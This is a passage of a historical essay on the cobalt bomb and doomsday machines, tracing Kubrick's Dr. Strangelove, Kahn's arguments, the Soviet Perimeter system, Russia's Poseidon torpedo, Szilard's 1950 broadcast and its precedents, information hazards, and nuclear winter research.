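The film director Stanley Kubrick learned of *Red Alert* from a review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1960, and Smith says Kubrick read the novel in October 1961. He intended to make a serious film. Stillman (2008) recounts in *Two of the MADdest Scientists* that Kubrick kept throwing out ideas because audiences would laugh at them, then decided after a month or so that these were the most truthful ones. *Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, which he wrote with George and the satirist Terry Southern, came out in January 1964.

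*Dr. Strangelove* took its plot from George's novel: the general, the recall code, the president who helps the Soviets shoot down his own aircraft, and the one bomber that gets through. The name of the machine and its automatic trigger came from Kahn. According to Menand, Kubrick met Kahn several times and had his producer read *On Thermonuclear War*. Wang (2014), in *Herman Kahn and the Bomb*, quotes the view that some of the dialogue was "virtually lifted" from the book. When a general in the film urges the president to choose between two "regrettable, but nevertheless distinguishable" outcomes, 20 million dead or 150 million, he echoes a table in which Kahn ranked "tragic but distinguishable postwar states".

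The scientist Dr. Strangelove is not in the novel. In *Nuclear Holocausts*, a study of atomic war in fiction, Brians says that Kubrick and Southern invented him, and describes him as a mixture of Kahn, Teller and Henry Kissinger. Smith thinks that George modeled him mainly on the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun when he turned the film into a book, but that Strangelove's words sound like Kahn's. Peter Sellers, who played the part, denied that it was based on Kissinger.

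In the film, the Soviet ambassador reveals that his country has a doomsday machine that will go off automatically if anyone attacks and that nobody can switch off. His government chose it because it cost much less than the arms race. Strangelove asks why the Soviets told no one about it, since the machine is pointless if it is secret. The ambassador replies that the premier was going to announce it the following Monday.

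The point is correct, because a threat can influence people only if they know about it before they act. Until it is announced, the Soviet machine has all the dangers of Kahn's design and none of the benefits. But announcing it would not have removed the danger, because Kahn's objection would still apply. The machine can deter a government that weighs the consequences, but it may not deter a deluded general, and once he has sent his bombers, the president and the premier can do nothing. Strangelove says that he had commissioned a study of such a machine and concluded that it was not a practical deterrent, so the film includes both the idea and Kahn's rejection of it.

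The ambassador says the machine could consist of fifty 100-megaton bombs jacketed with "cobalt thorium-G", and the radioactive cloud would last for 93 years. Fifty such bombs make 5 gigatons, half the size of Szilard's explosion. With ordinary cobalt, and on the same generous assumptions, the bombs would give people in the open about 8.5 sieverts in the first year, enough to kill a great many. Ninety-three years is nearly 18 half-lives of cobalt-60, after which only about one part in 200,000 would be left. The cobalt's radiation would drop below the natural background level after a little over sixty years.

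The ambassador gives 93 years as both the half-life of cobalt thorium-G, which does not exist, and the time until the danger ends. Half of the material would still be radioactive at that point, and it would give off its energy so slowly that the dose in the first year would be only about half a sievert. That is too low for the earth to be dead within ten months, as he claims it would be. Strangelove uses a circular slide rule to work out how long people would have to stay underground. Ptak identified it as a real one that was sold with a government handbook on the effects of nuclear weapons.

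Kahn seems to have taken the film in good humour. In a well-known story, he asked Kubrick for royalties and Kubrick told him that it did not work that way. *The New York Review of Books*, discussing one of Kahn's later books, called him "Our Lord of the Doomsday Machine". This was unfair on the central point, since he had described the machine in order to reject it. His critics had a better case against his calm talk of hundreds of millions of deaths. Kubrick was criticising more than Kahn. He told the *New York Times* that people were preoccupied with finding a technical solution to the problem of the bomb, and that there was none.

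### Perimeter

The Soviet Union later built a system that resembles part of Kahn's machine. Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. It was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles would be launched even if an American attack had killed the leadership. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it, described how it operated. In a crisis, the high command would switch it on. It would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions, such as tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure, and check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that would transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

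Perimeter differs from Kahn's machine in two ways. Its missiles were meant to strike the enemy, not kill everyone, so it is closer to his Homicide Pact. It also needed people to switch it on and to decide whether to launch. Accounts differ on whether it could ever work without them, but Yarynich said that the Soviet command had considered and rejected a fully automatic version.

The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, and it became publicly known in the United States only in 1993. Like the machine in the film, it made no sense as a deterrent if the enemy didn't know about it. But Yarynich thought that the system was also meant to restrain the Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation was certain, they could wait when radar showed a possible attack, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance. The system could restrain them even though it was secret, because they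 already knew about it.

### Poseidon

Journalists link the cobalt bomb most often to Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo. In November 2015 Russian television showed, apparently by accident, a page describing the torpedo, then called Status-6. It was meant to contaminate wide areas of an enemy's coast so badly that nobody could use them for a long time. The page did not mention cobalt, but the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* then suggested that the description would fit a cobalt bomb. Journalists have repeated the idea ever since, though no official source has confirmed it. In July 2026 *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026) described Poseidon's main task as carrying a powerful nuclear warhead to an enemy's coast and did not mention cobalt.

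Even with cobalt, Poseidon would be far too small to be a doomsday device. In 2018 a source in the Russian defence industry told the news agency TASS that the warhead had a yield of up to two megatons, one five-thousandth of Szilard's explosion. Earlier press reports put the yield at 100 megatons, which would still be only a hundredth. An explosion in shallow water might ruin a stretch of coast for decades, but much of its radioactive material would fall nearby or in the sea instead of spreading around the world.

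Russia has spoken openly about Poseidon since President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018. In late October 2025 he said a test had succeeded and the torpedo's reactor had run for the first time after a launch from a submarine. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines designed to carry Poseidon, was launched on 1 November 2025 and began sea trials on 17 August 2026. It reportedly has room for six of the torpedoes. Petrov (2026), for the Russian news site Vesti, quoted Putin in July 2026 as saying the work was in its final stage. At the end of October tests were still under way, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026), and Russian experts expected the first torpedoes to go on combat duty before 2030.

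## The cobalt bomb in the history of thinking about human extinction

### Whether Szilard was first

Szilard's device has influenced ideas much more than arsenals. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord credits Szilard with being the first to suggest a doomsday device, as do many other writers. The credit is fair for the broadcast as a whole, but most parts of the idea are older.

Novelists had imagined people ending the world on purpose well before 1950. In J. B. Priestley's *The Doomsday Men* (1938), a physicist and his brothers plan to do it from the Californian desert. Alfred Noyes's *The Last Man* (1940) is closer to Szilard's idea, because the great powers in it keep a death ray as a last resort and kill almost everyone when they use it.

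Scientists first imagined the end of the world as an accident. In 1922 the British chemist Francis Aston told an audience in Philadelphia that an experiment to release the energy of hydrogen might set off all the hydrogen on earth and turn the planet into a new star. Laurence, who retold the story in 1950, noted that most of this had turned out to be wrong. A similar fear returned during the war. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, reports that Teller's first rough equations suggested the bomb might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. Better calculations in the summer of 1942 indicated that it would not. These were probably the first serious calculations of whether a human act could end life on earth, though nobody was looking for a way to do it.

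Teller also came close to Szilard's method. In a passage that Laurence quotes, probably from an article of February 1947, he pointed out that radioactive substances decay at different rates, so an attacker could choose ones that would badly harm the victim but decay before the wind carried them back to the attacker's own country. Szilard reasoned about half-lives in the same way, for the opposite purpose. Teller added that it was "not even impossible to imagine" that a war fought with greatly improved atomic weapons would endanger the survival of man. He gave no quantity, and he was thinking of a war fought without restraint rather than a device meant to kill everyone.

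The nearest precedent was a secret report of 30 October 1949, in which the General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that its contamination could "easily be made more acute" by surrounding the deuterium with "uranium or other material". This is the principle of the cobalt bomb, which Szilard described in his broadcast four months later. They added that a bomb delivered by ship could be of any size. Six of the eight members present were alarmed about the possible global effects of radioactivity from only a few such bombs, and called the weapon an intolerable threat to the future of the human race. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "a danger to humanity as a whole".

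The government kept most of this report secret until 1974. Szilard was not on the committee, but he knew that scientists had been arguing about the bomb in private since October, and he may have heard the idea from one of them. He could also have worked it out alone, since every nuclear physicist knew about neutron activation.

Einstein had already made the general claim in his television warning of 12 February 1950. In the part that Bethe and colleagues reprinted in a footnote to the broadcast, he named "radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere" as the cause but didn't explain how a bomb would produce it or how many bombs it would take.

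Two weeks later Szilard described a way to kill everyone deliberately, estimated how much fuel it would take, and gave a reason for a government to threaten it. Others had mentioned some of these points separately, but he seems to have been the first to put them together and the first to give a figure for the fuel needed.

### Bravo, Hahn and the Russell-Einstein Manifesto

Szilard predicted in the broadcast that a hydrogen bomb, "as it would be made", would cause no more radioactivity than the carbon-14 that Bethe had described, but this soon proved wrong.

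On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini atoll. Its designers had surrounded the fusion fuel with uranium, which the General Advisory Committee had named as a way of making contamination worse. They did this to get a bigger explosion. Fast neutrons from fusion split the uranium, which releases more energy but also leaves large amounts of radioactive debris. The designers had expected four to six megatons, and early press reports put the result at about fourteen, according to *Experiment in Annihilation*, an article about the test. The later official figure is fifteen. The fallout poisoned several hundred people, including Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. A crew member died that September.

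After the Bravo test, people who feared for human survival could start from a real explosion instead of a hypothetical weapon and ask what hundreds like it would do. Within weeks, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, and three colleagues did this in a secret paper, which the historian David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb*. They thought that about a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make the whole earth uninhabitable.

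The cobalt bomb reached a wide European audience through Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had helped to discover nuclear fission. In a radio talk in February 1955, he asked whether cobalt-60 was a danger to mankind, in a hydrogen bomb with a cobalt casing, or a blessing, in the treatment of cancer. Newspapers had by then written so much about cobalt bombs that Hahn may have taken the idea from them rather than from Szilard. Five months later he helped to organise the Mainau Declaration, in which eighteen Nobel laureates warned, without mentioning cobalt, that existing weapons could contaminate the earth badly enough to destroy whole peoples.

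The Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Bertrand Russell made public on 9 July 1955, a few months after Einstein's death, was concerned with ordinary fallout from a large war, not the cobalt bomb. It described radioactive particles that rise into the upper air and gradually sink back as "deadly dust or rain", which sounds like Szilard's dust, but its example was the fishermen of the *Lucky Dragon*. It warned that such a war "might possibly put an end to the human race". Its physical case for extinction was weaker than Szilard's, because ordinary fallout fades much sooner than cobalt-60, but it concerned weapons that both superpowers were already making.

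### How historians place the broadcast

P. D. Smith gives Szilard the largest role. In *Doomsday Men* (2007), he presents the cobalt bomb as the point at which physicists caught up with novelists, who had dreamed since the nineteenth century of a weapon so terrible that it would end war or the world.

In *X-Risk* (2020), Thomas Moynihan argues that people discovered the possibility of human extinction during the Enlightenment, when they stopped assuming that nature would always preserve or replace intelligent life. On this view, Szilard found a way to cause something that thinkers had recognised as possible for well over a century. Émile Torres argues in *Human Extinction* (2023) that religious belief kept most people in the West from taking the possibility seriously until the nineteenth century. Torres dates the decisive change in attitudes to self-destruction to the mid-1950s, after the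 hydrogen bomb and the discovery of its fallout.

The reactions at the time support Torres on when informed people became convinced. In 1950 Lilienthal, Bacher and the physicists whom *Time* consulted could dismiss Szilard's dust. Far fewer experts would have dismissed fallout in 1955. Szilard has a better claim to the idea, which did not come from Bravo, that someone might deliberately arrange everyone's death. He had imagined a government threatening this to survive. Laurence soon went further and thought that another Hitler, facing certain defeat, might prefer to take all of humanity with him.

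### Lilienthal's attack

In a speech at New York's Town Hall on 1 March 1950, Lilienthal raised a question that researchers still argue about, whether it is wise to publicise a way of killing everyone. He attacked a "new Cult of Doom" and its "Oracles of Annihilation". According to the extract in TIME's *Cult of Doom*, he argued that frightening descriptions would not deter the Soviet leaders, since men who scare so easily do not come to rule a large part of the earth. He said such descriptions would only make Americans feel helpless, which would benefit the Communists. The report reprinted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists includes the more specific charge that the four speakers' suggestions "contained ideas the Russians may not yet have thought of".

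Both complaints can be true, because a ruler who is indifferent to horror may still be interested in a method. But Lilienthal could not say everything he knew. The General Advisory Committee had addressed its report to him, so he had good reason to know that American advisers had already thought of surrounding the fuel with other material. He had also opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, and in the same speech he called it a "mountainous error" to believe that ever bigger bombs would bring safety. He and Szilard disagreed more about what to tell the public than about the weapon.

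Szilard's reply about the burning house contrasted people who already knew about a fire with people who did not, though it is usually remembered as a contrast between a false alarm and a real fire. He agreed that shouting that a theatre was on fire would not help people who were already looking for a hidden exit, but the people in his burning house did not yet know about the fire. Szilard thought a warning was justified if it was true and told people something they needed to know in order to act, and he thought the American public needed such a warning. He also wondered whether scientists had been wrong to keep silent before Truman's announcement.

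Other scientists had struggled with the same choice. Bethe said on the air that he had opposed public discussion before the decision because it would tell the Russians that Americans thought the bomb feasible and push them to build one too. According to Galison and Bernstein, the *Bulletin*, which often criticised official secrecy, had decided not to publish speculation about the hydrogen bomb for the same reason. The General Advisory Committee had recommended that the government describe the destruction the bomb would cause but keep quiet about how to ignite it.

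### The broadcast as an information hazard

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. One type is the attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods to consider, so a warning about an especially powerful one can save them the search, even if every fact in the warning is already public.

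Szilard's broadcast fits this description well. Any nuclear physicist could have looked up which elements absorb neutrons, but Szilard picked out one use of this knowledge and said how much fuel it would take. His strategic argument was probably more hazardous than the physics. Governments have little reason to study a weapon that kills their own people, but Szilard gave them a reason by saying that the weapon could make a country "invincible".

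It may seem odd that Szilard did this, since he had assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty in the 1930s to keep it secret. Early in 1939, when he suspected that splitting uranium released neutrons, he tried to persuade Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot in Paris not to publish their results because he feared Germany would use them, but Joliot published anyway.

Szilard never treated secrecy as a principle. According to *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, when government money for chain-reaction research was slow to arrive, he drafted a letter for Einstein to send to the White House, warning that without funds Szilard would publish a paper on how a chain reaction in uranium could work. In November 1949 he opposed a public debate about the hydrogen bomb because he wanted the government to first offer the Soviet Union generous peace terms. Three months later,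 after the government had decided to develop the bomb, he spoke on the radio. Each time he considered what publication would lead to. Silence might have delayed a German bomb in 1939, but by 1950 physicists in both superpowers could repeat his calculation in an afternoon.

There is no good evidence that the broadcast led anyone to work on a weapon. American interest in radiological warfare, the use of radioactive material to poison people or land, predated it. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee listed producing such material among the uses of a proposed reactor, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence had already been pressing for a larger programme. Writers often say that the US Air Force later asked for cobalt-type bombs, usually without giving a source. The small British test in 1957 used cobalt as a tracer. Soviet records might show that the broadcast led to weapons work there,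 but the Soviet physicists who worried about extinction in 1954 were thinking about ordinary hydrogen bombs.

The benefits are just as hard to show. In a poll taken around the time of Truman's announcement, Americans divided almost evenly, 48 per cent to 45, on whether to go ahead with the bomb or seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. Galison and Bernstein report that by March 68 per cent wanted to seek international control first and 23 per cent did not. Einstein's statement, the twelve physicists' appeal and the broadcast all came between the two polls, so the scientists' warnings may have had some effect, though the polls may not be strictly comparable. The warnings did not change policy, and on 10 March Truman secretly approved preparations to produce hydrogen bombs, before anyone knew whether they would work.

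### From dust to smoke

Ord mentions the cobalt bomb only briefly in *The Precipice*. He estimates that killing everyone with fallout would take about ten times as many weapons as exist today, and adds that it might also require deliberately maximising the fallout, as with a cobalt bomb. He considers smoke the more serious danger, and most recent writers on nuclear extinction agree.

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war would produce enough smoke to darken the sky. Smoke from burning cities contains soot, which absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises with it. If the soot reaches the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can spread around the world and stay there for years. The ground beneath cools and crops fail. Nobody has to design a special weapon or want everyone dead for this to happen, and the victims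 would include people who never received a harmful dose of radiation.

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tons of soot into the stratosphere. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University calculated that a similar amount of soot would cut the world's maize harvest by about 80 per cent, and that about five million tons from a regional war would cut it by 7 per cent.

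Researchers disagree most about how much soot would get that high. A group at Los Alamos modelled a regional war in 2018 and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a nuclear winter. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the question in 2025 and found large uncertainties at every step, from the explosions to the fires, the smoke and the harvest. Even in the worst of these estimates, some people survive, especially in places such as New Zealand that are far from the targets and grow more food than they need. As with Szilard's dust, there is therefore much stronger evidence for a catastrophe that could kill most people than for extinction.

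Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND in Kahn's time, argued that the superpowers had nevertheless built a doomsday machine. In 1961 he saw an official estimate that the American war plan would kill roughly 600 million people, about a fifth of the world's population. The planners had left out deaths from fire, and nobody yet knew about the effects of smoke. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg concluded that the plan, if carried out, would have starved nearly everyone, including the Americans, and that the forces now on alert in the United States and Russia could still do so.

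Unlike Kahn's machine, Ellsberg's would launch its missiles only if people decided to. Ellsberg thought this was less of a safeguard than it seems, since leaders who believe they are under attack may have only minutes to decide, and both sides have given subordinates the power to launch in some circumstances. As in *Dr. Strangelove*, the machine's danger also could not deter people who did not know about it. Until the 1980s, nobody knew that the smoke might kill the attacker's own people.

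### The price of a doomsday machine

Kahn returned to the subject in *On Escalation* (1965) and asked how the danger would change with the machine's price. Wellerstein quotes the passage at length in *Doomsday on the Cheap* (2013).

| Price of a doomsday machine | Kahn's judgement |
|---|---|
| $10 | The end of the world is almost inevitable, and the only question is when |
| Thousands or hundreds of thousands of dollars | Hardly any better, because enough blackmailers and psychopaths could pay |
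| Millions or tens of millions | Much better, because few could pay, but still very dark |
| Ten to a hundred times more | Better again by an order of magnitude |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | Unlikely to affect international relations directly |

Kahn thought that if a doomsday device cost ten dollars, the only conceivable protection would be for a "disciplined absolutist power elite" to control all the relevant knowledge, and he doubted that even this would last. Szilard's bombs would be much more expensive, and only the largest nations could afford them.

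Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, applied the argument to biology. Between 2008 and 2012 the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $10 million to about $10,000, and the cost of making DNA was falling too. He thought it would probably be decades before students could make biological weapons in an ordinary laboratory, but that nuclear weapons had been "the easy case" by comparison. A biologist replied that vaccines were also becoming easier to make and that natural limits on how diseases spread would keep diseases from being doomsday devices. Wellerstein answered that a vaccine takes time to develop and deliver.

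Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his main example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He imagined Szilard discovering this in 1933 and realising that he must keep it secret, but then that others were bound to find it too. Like Kahn, Bostrom thought that a world with such a weapon could survive only under very strong control. He proposed effective global government and close surveillance of everyone, though he stressed how dangerous these could be.

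Unlike Kahn, Bostrom also counts expensive weapons. In one of his types of vulnerability, a few powerful governments can cause a catastrophe and have a strong incentive to do so. This describes Szilard's ultimatum better than Kahn's price list does, because a government losing a long war has both the money and the motive.

Kahn also assumed that a government would have to set out to buy a doomsday machine. According to *Atomic Audit*, a Brookings Institution study, the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1996 dollars) on nuclear weapons and related programmes between 1940 and 1996. Allowing for inflation, that is ten to a hundred times the price Kahn considered prohibitive. If Ellsberg is right, the United States built a doomsday machine despite the price, because it bought the weapons one at a time and for other reasons.
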